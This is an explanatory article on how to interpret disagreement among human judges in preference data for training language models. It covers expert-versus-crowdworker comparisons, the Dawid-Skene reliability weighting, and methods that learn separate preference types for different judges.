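| Groups of judges | experts and crowdworkers | authors and recruited experts |
| Comparisons in which both groups were unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
| The groups gave different answers, counting ties | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| The groups picked opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that changed places in the ranking | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because unanimous comparisons tend to be easier. But over all 10,461 comparisons, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one resolves split votes. It is 2.5% when every split counts as a tie.

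The 9.2% also doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. Suppose all four judges are interchangeable, and each picks the usual winner of a pair 82% of the time. If we ignore ties and count only comparisons where both groups are unanimous, the groups will pick opposite winners about 9% of the time by chance. Comparing two experts with two other experts would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance, but MultiPref has only two experts per comparison.

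Another of Jha's results is better evidence that the groups differ. Three language models that judged a sample of the pairs agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. That would be unlikely if the groups were interchangeable, although they could differ in how careful they were rather than in what they valued.

The unchanged model rankings are less reassuring than they look. Switching from experts to crowdworkers typically changed a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points, and most of the six models were further apart than that. Even so, when Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed places 28% of the time. He estimates that this probability would be 86% for ten models and over 99.9% for twenty, if they were spread evenly over the same range of win rates.

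A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so a stable ranking of six chatbots is weak evidence that the model's training data are sound. Random disagreements can still average out over similar responses, but lasting differences between the groups can't, so the reward model will depend on which group the developer hired.

### Treating disagreement as error

If a question has a right answer, such as which of two summaries misstates a contract, judges who disagree can't all be right. The sensible response is to work out whom to trust. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to do this without knowing any of the right answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference data. The method usually goes as follows:

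1. Estimate the probability of each possible right answer to each comparison, starting with the share of judges who gave it.
2. Using these probabilities, estimate an error table for each judge, which gives the chance of each reply for each possible right answer. Also estimate how common each right answer is overall.
3. Recalculate the probabilities for each comparison. Multiply how common an answer is overall by the chance that each judge would have replied as they did if it were right, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
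4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

Each round makes the observed replies at least as probable as before, but the process can stop at a solution that isn't the best.

Suppose Ann is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cara are each right 60% of the time. Ann picks *a*, while Ben and Cara pick *b*. If both answers are equally common overall, the weight for *a* is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for *b* is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The method therefore gives *a* an 80% chance of being right, even though most of the judges picked *b*.

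The judges' accuracies can be worked out from how often they agree. If two judges make independent errors and are right with probabilities q₁ and q₂, they agree with probability r = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂), so

2r − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1).

Ann agrees with Ben 58% of the time and with Cara 58% of the time, while Ben and Cara agree 52% of the time. The values of 2r − 1 are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. For Ann, (2q − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so q is either 0.9 or 0.1. As with repeat rates, agreement can't show which is correct, so choosing 0.9 requires assuming that the judges are right more often than wrong.

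Huang and colleagues let each judge answer a, b or a tie. They score a judge's reliability by averaging the judge's chances of giving the right answer, and they drop comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie. In training, a comparison counts for more if reliable judges agree about it. Every weight lies between one half and 1, so a unanimous comparison never counts more than twice as much as an evenly split one. They report that this improves on standard training methods.

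The method can go badly wrong if the judges have different tastes. Suppose three judges always prefer the sweeter wine and two always prefer the drier one. The calculation treats the sweeter wine as the right answer every time and gives the two dissenters an accuracy of zero. It also counts their votes for the drier wine as evidence for the sweeter one, because these two judges are always "wrong". Huang and colleagues' formula gives the dissenters' votes no weight when the program measures agreement, so if we ignore ties, a three-to-two split gets the same training weight as a unanimous vote.

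Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary and that they don't mean to force a single correct answer. But the program still trains on the sweet wine as the winner, which overrides the preference of the two people who like dry wine.

### Treating disagreement as difference

If the judges are reporting their own tastes, both groups can be right. A single ranking then gives some people the wrong wine, however much data it uses. The alternative is to learn several preference models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that alternate between guessing each judge's type and fitting a separate model to each type. The procedure resembles Dawid and Skene's, but it infers each judge's type instead of the right answer.

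Suppose half the judges pick the sweeter wine 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time. If a judge picks the sweeter wine in three of four comparisons, the probability of those answers in that order is 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 for a judge in the first group and 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009 for a judge in the second. The judge is therefore almost 99% likely to belong to the first group.

This works only if the program knows which answers came from the same person. With one anonymous answer from each judge, the sweeter wine wins half the time, just as it would if everyone flipped a coin. With two answers from each judge, about different pairs of wines, the program can start to tell the types apart, because someone who picked the sweeter wine the first time will probably do so again. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on features, two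 comparisons per judge are enough to recover the whole distribution of types.

Anonymous answers can be enough if they contain more information. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) studies two people who both answer every question, without the program knowing who gave which answer. In one example, the program asks what price would make a car with a range of 400 km as attractive as a €30,000 car with a range of 200 km. The answers are €34,000 and €43,000, so one person would pay €20 for each extra kilometre and the other €65.

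Now suppose the next question is about going from 100 to 200 km, and the answers work out at €30 and €80 per kilometre. These answers don't show whether the person who said €20 before now says €30 or €80. A third question, about going from 100 to 400 km, can settle this if each euro is always worth the same to a given person. If the same person gave both lower figures, the two people will pay €7,000 and €21,000 in total. Otherwise, they will pay €12,000 and €16,000.

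Auriau and colleagues extended this linking of neighbouring ranges into a full procedure. They proved that a finite number of questions always identifies both people's value functions. The proof assumes that there are exactly two people, that they make no errors, and that each person's value is a sum over the criteria, made up of straight-line segments whose end points are given to the program. The questions ask for amounts, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary comparisons, which give only an order.

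After learning the types, designers still have to decide how to use them. Halpern and colleagues list several options, including showing users more than one response, letting them choose a type, and picking a type at random for each reply. If everyone has to share one wine, the types don't show whose preference is stronger, because a judge who always picks b may strongly prefer it or may just be very consistent.

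A program that looks for types of judge may also find types that don't exist. With only a few answers per judge, some judges will pick the sweeter wine every time by luck, and the program may treat them as a type. In that case, a single model fitted to everyone's answers would give better predictions.

### Data that would separate error from difference

Any test needs records of who gave each answer, and many data sets don't include them. Jha couldn't use two of the four he looked at for his analysis. In one, no two people judged the same item, and the other was published with only combined scores.

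Repeating questions is the next step. The table shows three groups of judges who all pick a over b 60% of the time.

| Group | Two different judges disagree | One judge gives two different answers | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone wavers, and picks a 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick a and 40% always pick b | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick a and the rest have no preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |

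Saravanan and colleagues proved that the gap between the first two percentages in each row measures lasting differences between judges. Researchers can measure the rest by offering a "no preference" button. Both measurements are needed because repeated answers alone can't distinguish a group in which everyone wavers from one in which some people waver and others have no preference.

The guarantees for individual questions require many answers to each one, but a developer can average the gap over thousands of questions, repeating each only once. The proof assumes that a judge's first and second answers are linked only by the judge's lasting preferences. If judges remember their first answers, the gap will overstate how much they differ.

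Even a real, lasting difference between judges may be an error. A judge who always picks the longer response will repeat her choices, and so will one who likes detail. We can distinguish these judges using pairs in which the longer response is known to be wrong. If Cara picks the wrong response as often as she disagrees with the others elsewhere, her votes should count for less. If she gets those pairs right and disagrees only about style, she probably has different taste, and a second preference model would represent her better than a lower reliability score.
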